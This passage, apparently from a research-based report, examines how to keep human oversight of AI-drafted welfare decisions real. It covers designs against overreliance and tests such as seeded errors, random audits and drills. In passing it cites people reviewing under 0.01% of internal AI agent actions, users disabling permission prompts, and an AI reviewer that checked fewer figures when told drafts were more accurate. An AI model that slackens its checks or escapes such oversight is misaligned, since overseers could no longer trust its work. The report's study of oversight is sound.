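So taking part seems to have helped more than waiting, mainly by making later checks faster. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the study, because Su and colleagues recruited the clock group afterwards instead of assigning people at random. People had also just written about the sources that the passages covered, so the study doesn't show that they would check an unfamiliar subject faster.

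### Evidence without a verdict

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that AI systems leave out the verdict. In this approach, called evaluative AI, the system presents competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each (Yin, Miller and colleagues, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, 2026). Most current systems instead "recommend and defend". *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) points out that users of such systems can do little except react to the recommendation, whereas evaluative AI lets them choose which options to explore.

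Results so far are mixed. In the simulated medical emergencies described earlier, Mastrianni and colleagues found a significant improvement only when the display included recommendations. In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite an aviation study in which pilots relied less on wrong advice when a system supported their thinking throughout than when it recommended an airport. The supportive system highlighted constraints at nearby airports, for example.

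*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* compares designs more directly. In this 2026 experiment, 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a text. They were randomly assigned to work alone, to use one of three designs that included a recommendation, or to see evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. People performed equally well in all conditions, but the design affected their bias, meaning how readily they said the theme was present. A department that measured only accuracy would miss a similar shift in its own decisions, which could mean more refusals.

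Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza are testing a version in which clinicians see two competing diagnoses, each with arguments. They had not finished collecting data when they described the trial in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* (2025). All participants use the ordinary system first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of any difference between the two systems.

Leaving out the verdict doesn't help if the evidence is wrong. A screen that lists "income of €2,400" as a reason to refuse repeats the double count. The officer needs to see the payslips, and people seem to look at sources that are easy to reach. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, put the documents on the same screen as the AI's prediction. About two thirds of participants opened every document, and almost all opened at least one for each claim. Participants could evaluate the AI's output successfully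 whichever type of explanation they got.

### Questions and comments instead of answers

A system can also present the officer with questions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both.

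The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort, though users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining the two kinds of question may be ineffective or even harmful. The questions about assumptions may have worked better because they point to something that may already be wrong. "What does this refusal take for granted?" could lead the officer to the two payslips, while she can answer "What if the claimant earned less?" without checking the income figure.

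The AI can also comment on the officer's own reasoning. If she instead answers first and then sees the AI's draft, she has two separate analyses to compare. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that she has to reason backwards from the AI's conclusion. Reicherts and colleagues built a tool called ExtendAI to avoid this. Users wrote their plan and reasons, and GPT-4o inserted feedback into their text. The researchers compared it with RecommendAI, which used the same model to recommend what to buy or sell. Twenty-one people, nearly all experienced investors, managed a simulated portfolio of funds with each tool, in random order.

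| | ExtendAI | RecommendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 17.5 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Mental effort score | 57.0 | 52.5 |
| Found it helpful | 81% | 71% |
| Got new insights from it | 52% | 67% |
| Confident before seeing the result | 67% | 86% |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 67% | 43% |
| Preferred it overall | 10 people | 11 people |

ExtendAI built its feedback into users' own reasoning. The main benefit was that some users found the feedback easier to check, and the main drawback was that it tended to stay within ideas they already had. RecommendAI more often suggested something they had not considered, though some users followed it without much thought. People who had worked out a detailed plan before seeing ExtendAI's comments got little from them, partly because they held on to the plan. Some read the feedback as confirmation, and one worried that this would make him overconfident.

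With ExtendAI, the officer might find a gap in her calculation but not be reminded of a supplement she had forgotten. The study is too small to show which tool leads to better decisions. Portfolios became slightly more balanced across countries with ExtendAI and across sectors with RecommendAI, but the researchers did not test any of the differences for statistical significance. They also made up the market prices, so people's satisfaction with the result depended partly on the scenario.

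### Extra checks only where the risk is high

Limiting friction to risky files saves time. Suppose answering first takes the officer four extra minutes per file, or 400 minutes for 100 files. The drafting system in the earlier example gets 42% of difficult claims and 2% of simple ones wrong, and a fifth of claims are difficult. Using the step only on the difficult claims would take 80 minutes and cover 8.4 of the 10 expected errors, or 84%.

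Prompting people to doubt the AI in the right cases is not enough. In one condition, Bansal and colleagues had the AI show a counter-argument only when its confidence was low. In each of the two sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were in the half where it was less confident. People agreed with the AI less often on that half, as intended, but their final accuracy was not significantly better than with the confidence display alone. Once they doubted the AI, they still had to find the right answer themselves, and they had little to alert them to the eighth error, which was in the more confident half. An officer who doubts the AI is better placed if she can open the payslips or refer the file.

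### How a check becomes a formality

Lin and colleagues describe six ways these designs turn into box-checking and offer a remedy for each. They report no experiment of their own, but other studies support parts of the list.

The evidence is strongest for persuasive explanations and misleading cues. Lin and colleagues call the first "explanation theater", in which the AI's reasons win the user over instead of helping her find faults. This fits what Bansal and colleagues found on two of their three tasks. Lin and colleagues suggest showing assumptions, missing evidence and ways the output could fail, and Ghosh and colleagues' results for questions about assumptions are consistent with this. Misleading cues are confident words or visual signals that make people stop checking too soon. The longer explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues were one such cue, because they raised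 people's confidence without improving their judgment. For these cues, Lin and colleagues suggest marking uncertainty and prompting a check wherever the AI's tone is too confident.

The evidence partly supports two concerns about these designs: that they add too much friction, and that they give novices and experts the same help. Trials show that friction can take time and make a system seem complex, but their participants were paid, so they can't show whether employees would avoid it. The best sign of avoidance comes from ordinary use of Claude Code, where many people turned off the permission prompts. Lin and colleagues recommend friction only when a case is new, uncertain or high-stakes. Buçinca and colleagues found that benefits differed between people, but they compared people by how much they enjoy thinking, not by experience. None of the trials above tested whether adapting the design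 to each user helps.

If managers reward speed, officers will get through each prompt as fast as they can, though the evidence for this is indirect. Shaw and Nave's experiment suggests that rewards may matter, but it used money and feedback to reward correct answers, not speed. Lin and colleagues propose counting time spent on checks and referrals as good performance.

Ritual is the least tested of the six because it takes time to develop and most of these trials lasted a single session. An officer who must give a reason for every approval may think carefully in the first week and type "income checked" on every file by the third month. Refusals fell during Anthropic's test of permission prompts, which suggests that repetition matters, although those prompts asked only for a click. The remedy is to ask specific questions less often. A department can look for ritual by counting how many written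 reasons are identical or copied from the draft.

### When each design has evidence in its favour

| Design | Evidence in its favour | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Less overreliance, in work by Vasconcelos and colleagues | Checking is easier or more worthwhile than trusting |
| Displayed uncertainty | Better estimates of whether the AI is right | Confidence is lower for wrong answers, and the user can act on the doubt |
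| Answer first | Less overreliance in the study by Buçinca and colleagues | Following wrong advice does more harm than losing time and some good advice |
| Delayed advice | Similar results to answering first, and faster later checks in the study by Su and colleagues | People work on the task before they get the advice |
| Evidence without a verdict | Less overreliance among pilots | The sources are close at hand, and the user knows enough to weigh them |
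| Questions or critiques | Less overreliance in the study by Ghosh and colleagues | The questions target what the output takes for granted |
| Risk-triggered check | Less agreement with doubtful advice, but no proven gain in accuracy | The trigger finds most errors, and the user can resolve the flagged cases |

For the welfare department, the easiest change is to show the payslips beside the income figure on every file. It could then ask the officer to decide irregular files before seeing the draft, since drafts for those files are wrong often enough to justify the extra time. If she starts to reject more good drafts than bad ones, the extra step is making decisions less accurate.

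## Testing a whole human–AI system

The department has to test its officers, AI, screens and procedures together to learn whether a change, such as asking officers to decide first, has improved decisions, because an accurate AI can still fail in use. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but was unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons that became apparent only there.

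Suppose the department has 20 officers and decides 10,000 claims a month. Before it launches the drafting system, two experienced assessors agree on the right decision for several hundred closed files. The officers then decide some of these files alone and others with the AI. The results without AI are a baseline for how well the officers assessed claims before the launch, which the department can't measure later. Once the system is running, the department can keep testing it with seeded errors, random audits, unassisted tests and drills.

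### Seeded errors

The department can plant known mistakes among the officers' files in five steps:

1. Someone outside the officers' team collects mistakes from past appeals, such as a wage counted twice, and builds fictional claims around them.
2. She makes a correct version of each claim, to measure how often officers reject good drafts.
3. Each month she mixes 100 wrong and 100 correct test claims into the queues, never giving one officer both versions.
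4. Officers decide these claims as usual, and the software holds back the letters.
5. The software tells each officer which claims were tests, and the department records what she caught.

If the AI also chooses which drafts officers see, testers have to plant the errors before it chooses. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that people at these companies review less than 0.01% of what internal AI agents do, so planting errors only among the reviewed cases would test very little there.

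Recent tests of AI systems that review scientific papers offer some hints about which errors to plant. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses subtle, clear and blatant errors, and spreads them over several copies of a paper so that no copy has suspiciously many. If a welfare officer missed a blatant error, that would suggest the officer never looked, while a missed subtle error might only mean that it was hard to spot. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Every system missed the same seven, all of them omissions. People may do better, but a department that plants only wrong figures won't learn whether officers notice omissions, such as a missing disability supplement.

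Some errors, like the double-counted wage, should also be impossible to detect from the draft alone. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) tested 20 people with eight planted defects, three of which they could detect only by checking a claim against its evidence.

### The airport precedent

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners in this way. In threat image projection, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat, she presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, she has to examine the bag again without the added image. The projections also make threats appear more often, which should help screeners notice real ones.

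*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats. The study covered almost 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than for projected ones, so a screener who finds 90% of projected threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

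A reliable score for one person needs a lot of data. It took roughly 100 projections per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, which took between 159 and 324 projections, depending on the half-year. The number grew because most screeners' scores rose towards the maximum, leaving few differences to measure. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

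Some projections also look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) tested 83 screeners on images from a real airport. In about one image in six, the fictional item lay at an odd angle to the things around it, which made it easier to spot. Without this flaw, the share of threats missed at the airport would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Simple bags distorted the results more. Without them, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. The department should therefore plant many of its errors in messy files, where real errors are likely to go unnoticed.

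### Random audits

Seeded errors test only for mistakes that someone thought of. To find others, the department can repeat the audit described earlier every three months, with 400 random decisions each time. The sample must include drafts that officers accepted, so that the audit can detect rubber-stamping, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. The assessor, who sees neither the draft nor the officer's decision, also records how serious each error is and how long it went unnoticed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes both measures for audits of AI-generated research work.

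Assessors make mistakes too, so two of them should independently decide the same part of the sample. If they disagree on 6% of files, an apparent error rate of 8% among officers may mostly reflect unclear rules.

The audit can also show whether the seeded errors are realistic. Suppose 50 of the 400 drafts were wrong and officers corrected 40 of them, or 80%. If the same officers catch 95% of seeded errors, the seeded errors are probably too easy to spot.

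### Unassisted tests

Twice a year, each officer decides 20 closed files without drafts, summaries or risk scores. She gives her reasons and may refer a file, so that assessors can separately score the three capacities in Lin and colleagues' threshold. Someone has to supervise, because many people in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot used AI against instructions. The department needs two sets of files. Half of the officers start with each set, and they swap six months later, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for a change in skill.

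The files should include some of the kinds of error seeded each month. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, likewise suggests measuring how many seeded faults reviewers catch unaided. An officer who finds duplicate payslips in this test but misses them in her daily work still has the skill but has stopped looking, so a better screen or fewer files may help more than training. If she misses them in both, she needs to practise.

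### Drills

A drill adds seeded errors to the earlier comparison of time limits. It uses copies of closed files, so no claimant has to wait. Half of the officers, chosen at random, work at the normal pace, and the others get half the time per file or 50% more files. The drill has to last long enough for the pressure to affect performance. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on security research, cites projection data in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes under a high workload, so a five-minute drill might have missed the decline.

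The department can also break something on purpose and measure how the whole system recovers. The National Academies describe how Gorman and colleagues in 2019 measured the human and machine parts of a simulated system before, during and after a disturbance. This method can show how the parts depend on each other. The committee found it promising but said it needed more research and validation.

For example, the department could install a faulty update on a test copy of the drafting system, so that it reads weekly wages as monthly ones. Suppose the fault starts at 9:00, an officer reports it at 10:30, a manager stops the drafts at 14:30, and decisions are right again by 16:00. Noticing the fault took 90 minutes, but acting on the report took another four hours. Training officers to spot faults faster could save at most 90 minutes of the seven hours, so the department should start by giving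 someone on duty the power to stop the drafts.

### Reading the results together

These tests reveal little about whether claimants can get a wrong decision changed. Counting objections is not enough to judge that. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also checking how accessible the process is, how long it takes, how many corrections it produces, whether the same problem recurs and whether a different person re-examines the case. The department could ask volunteers to pose as claimants and appeal against refusals that it knows are wrong.

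Each capacity then has at least one measure, and each measure can change for an innocent reason.

| Capacity | Measure | Comparison needed | Failure signature | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Seeded errors caught | The same kinds of error in earlier months | Catches fall from 80% to 50% | The new errors are harder |
| Trust | Drafts overridden | The AI's error rate in the audit | Overrides fall from 10% to 2% | The AI has improved |
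| Contestability | Objections raised, and valid test objections upheld | Wrong decisions found in the audit | Objections fall from 40 a month to 5 | Fewer decisions are wrong |
| Decisions under pressure | Wrong and late decisions in a drill | Other officers on the same files at the normal pace | Wrong decisions double when time is halved | The hurried group was less experienced |

A fall in overrides from 10% to 2% shows why the department needs more than one test. Suppose officers never reject a good draft, and that they catch seeded and real errors equally often.

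| | Drafts wrong (audit) | Seeded errors caught | Overrides | Decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.5% | 80 of 100 | 10% | 2.5% |
| After, with a better AI | 2.5% | 80 of 100 | 2% | 0.5% |
| After, with rubber-stamping | 12.5% | 16 of 100 | 2% | 10.5% |

The last two rows have the same override rate, but the department makes 21 times as many wrong decisions in one as in the other. In a real office, overrides might also fall because officers have stopped rejecting good drafts, and the correct test claims would show this.

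Twenty seeded errors would be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 16%. But to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%, the department would need about 300 seeded errors in each period, or three months of testing before and after.

### What a perfect score proves

If officers catch all 20 errors in a test, they may still miss some in future. Officers who miss a share m of such errors will catch all 20 with probability (1 − m)²⁰. The largest m for which this happens at least 5% of the time is

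m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

The department can therefore say with 95% confidence only that officers miss no more than about 14% of errors like these. With more errors in the test, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of errors.

| Errors planted, all caught | True miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same formula to the decision to stop checking an AI's drafts. In his example, checking is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below that, an organisation would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

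The limits are worst for rare, serious errors. Suppose the AI merges two people's records in one draft in 5,000, about twice a month, and the wrong person loses her housing support. If only two of the 20 seeded errors are of this kind, catching both still leaves a possible miss rate of 78% for the most serious error. An audit of 400 decisions will probably contain no such case.

The department could plant 59 merged records in one month, but officers would then see about 30 times as many as usual, start to expect them and probably catch more. If it planted one a month, the test would take almost five years. The department therefore can't rely on a test to show that people will catch such an error. It needs a safeguard that works even when nobody notices the error, such as a phone call to every claimant before her housing support stops.

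### Whether to combine the measures

A single score is easy to report but can hide the loss of a whole capacity, just as an officer's average test score hid her weak boundary awareness. A department's officers may find nearly every wrong draft while most of their objections change nothing. If the department scores 95 out of 100 on each of attention, trust and decisions under pressure, but 35 on contestability, its average is still 80.

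Setting a minimum for each capacity avoids this, but chance then becomes a bigger problem. If the true value of all four is 80 and the department measures each with 20 cases, the lowest of the four results will average about 71. A department with a minimum of 75 would often fail without having a real problem. It should retest any capacity that falls below the minimum before changing anything, unless the result is so low that waiting would be dangerous.

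A composite score also needs weights, which nobody can set without deciding how much an error matters compared with an officer's time. Lijo instead calculates the break-even cost of an error:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task.

If an AI saves 18 minutes per task but causes three extra errors per 100 tasks, it saves time overall only if each extra error wastes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03). A manager who knows how much time an error wastes can then decide whether to use the AI. In the earlier example, a wrong refusal took up 20 hours (1,200 minutes) of the claimant's time, so on these figures the AI would not be worth using.

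### When people learn the test

Officers may come to recognise test claims by an odd name or a missing call history, and catch errors in those claims while skimming the rest. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that some screeners said they had detected projected threats because the images looked artificial. The department can build its test claims from closed files with the names changed, and replace them regularly. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

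Officers can also raise their catch rate by rejecting anything unusual, so the department should always report that rate beside the share of correct test claims they rejected. The airport data had no usable record of false alarms, so Buser and colleagues couldn't tell better detection from greater suspicion. If managers' bonuses depend on the catch rate, they have a reason to plant easy errors, so an outsider should choose the errors.

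Even honest officers may check more carefully because they know about the test. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer that was told the drafts were ten times more accurate than they were checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than a correctly informed reviewer did. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, while the correctly informed reviewer let none through. If people behave similarly, seeded errors make them more careful by raising the error rate they expect. That is useful, but the test scores may then overstate how well officers check when no errors are seeded. The department could pause the seeding for a month and see whether the next audit finds more errors.

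### Monitoring, harm and blame

The testing would take this department's officers about 80 hours a month, or 2.5% of their working time. This estimate assumes four minutes for each test claim and 20 minutes for each file in an audit or unassisted test. It excludes time spent on drills and on preparing errors.

Officers also have to accept being watched. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their projection scores, and EU rules require extra training for those who score below a threshold. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2018), an ethnographic study, reports that projection had unintended effects, which could increase workers' resistance. The department should tell officers that it plants errors, what it records and who sees the results.

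It shouldn't use the results to rank officers. Suppose all 20 officers would catch 90% of errors in the long run. On a test with 20 errors each, two or three of them would probably score 80% or less by chance. At five seeded errors per officer a month, it would take 20 months to reach the 100 that gave airports even a rough comparison. Lin and colleagues add that blaming individual negligence misdiagnoses the problem, because the workflow and the incentives displace people from real control. A low score for the whole team should lead managers to look first at the screen, the workload and the rules.

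A seeded error that escapes the test could hurt someone. Using fictional claimants avoids most of this risk, but the department must still check each evening that no test letter has gone out and no test payment is waiting. A hospital should seed errors only in past cases or simulations, because a clinician may act on a false result within minutes.

Before the first test, the department also has to decide who will act on a bad result. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies the assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. For instance, if officers catch fewer than 70% of seeded errors two months running, the head of benefits must return all irregular claims to unassisted assessment within one working day. She needs the authority to do this without asking the supplier. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns of "fictional human oversight", which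 keeps up the appearance of control while weakening it in practice. A test would add to that appearance if nobody had to act on a bad result.

### How far anyone has validated these tests

Nobody appears to have validated these tests, alone or together, as a measure of cognitive integrity. The airport study comes closest, because it compared scores on planted threats with success at finding real smuggled objects. But it covers one kind of visual search at one airport, so its results may not carry over to office work.

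The wider research offers limited help. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that most work on human oversight of AI is either largely conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. *Beyond Optimization* (2026), a preprint, tests a related idea, perceptual integrity, with about 600 people who chose a project manager with an AI's advice. Those who had to follow the advice averaged 3.28 out of 5, and those who could change it averaged 3.65. The score comes from a questionnaire about whether the decision matched people's own understanding, so it doesn't measure whether they chose well.

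To validate the tests, researchers could run them in several dozen offices and count the wrong decisions that later audits find. Low scores should predict more wrong decisions, and predict them better than the AI's accuracy and the override rate alone. The researchers should also check whether the four capacities vary separately, because one measure would be enough if they always rise and fall together. Until someone does this, a department can use the tests to find particular faults, such as officers missing duplicate payslips, but not to certify that it has cognitive integrity.
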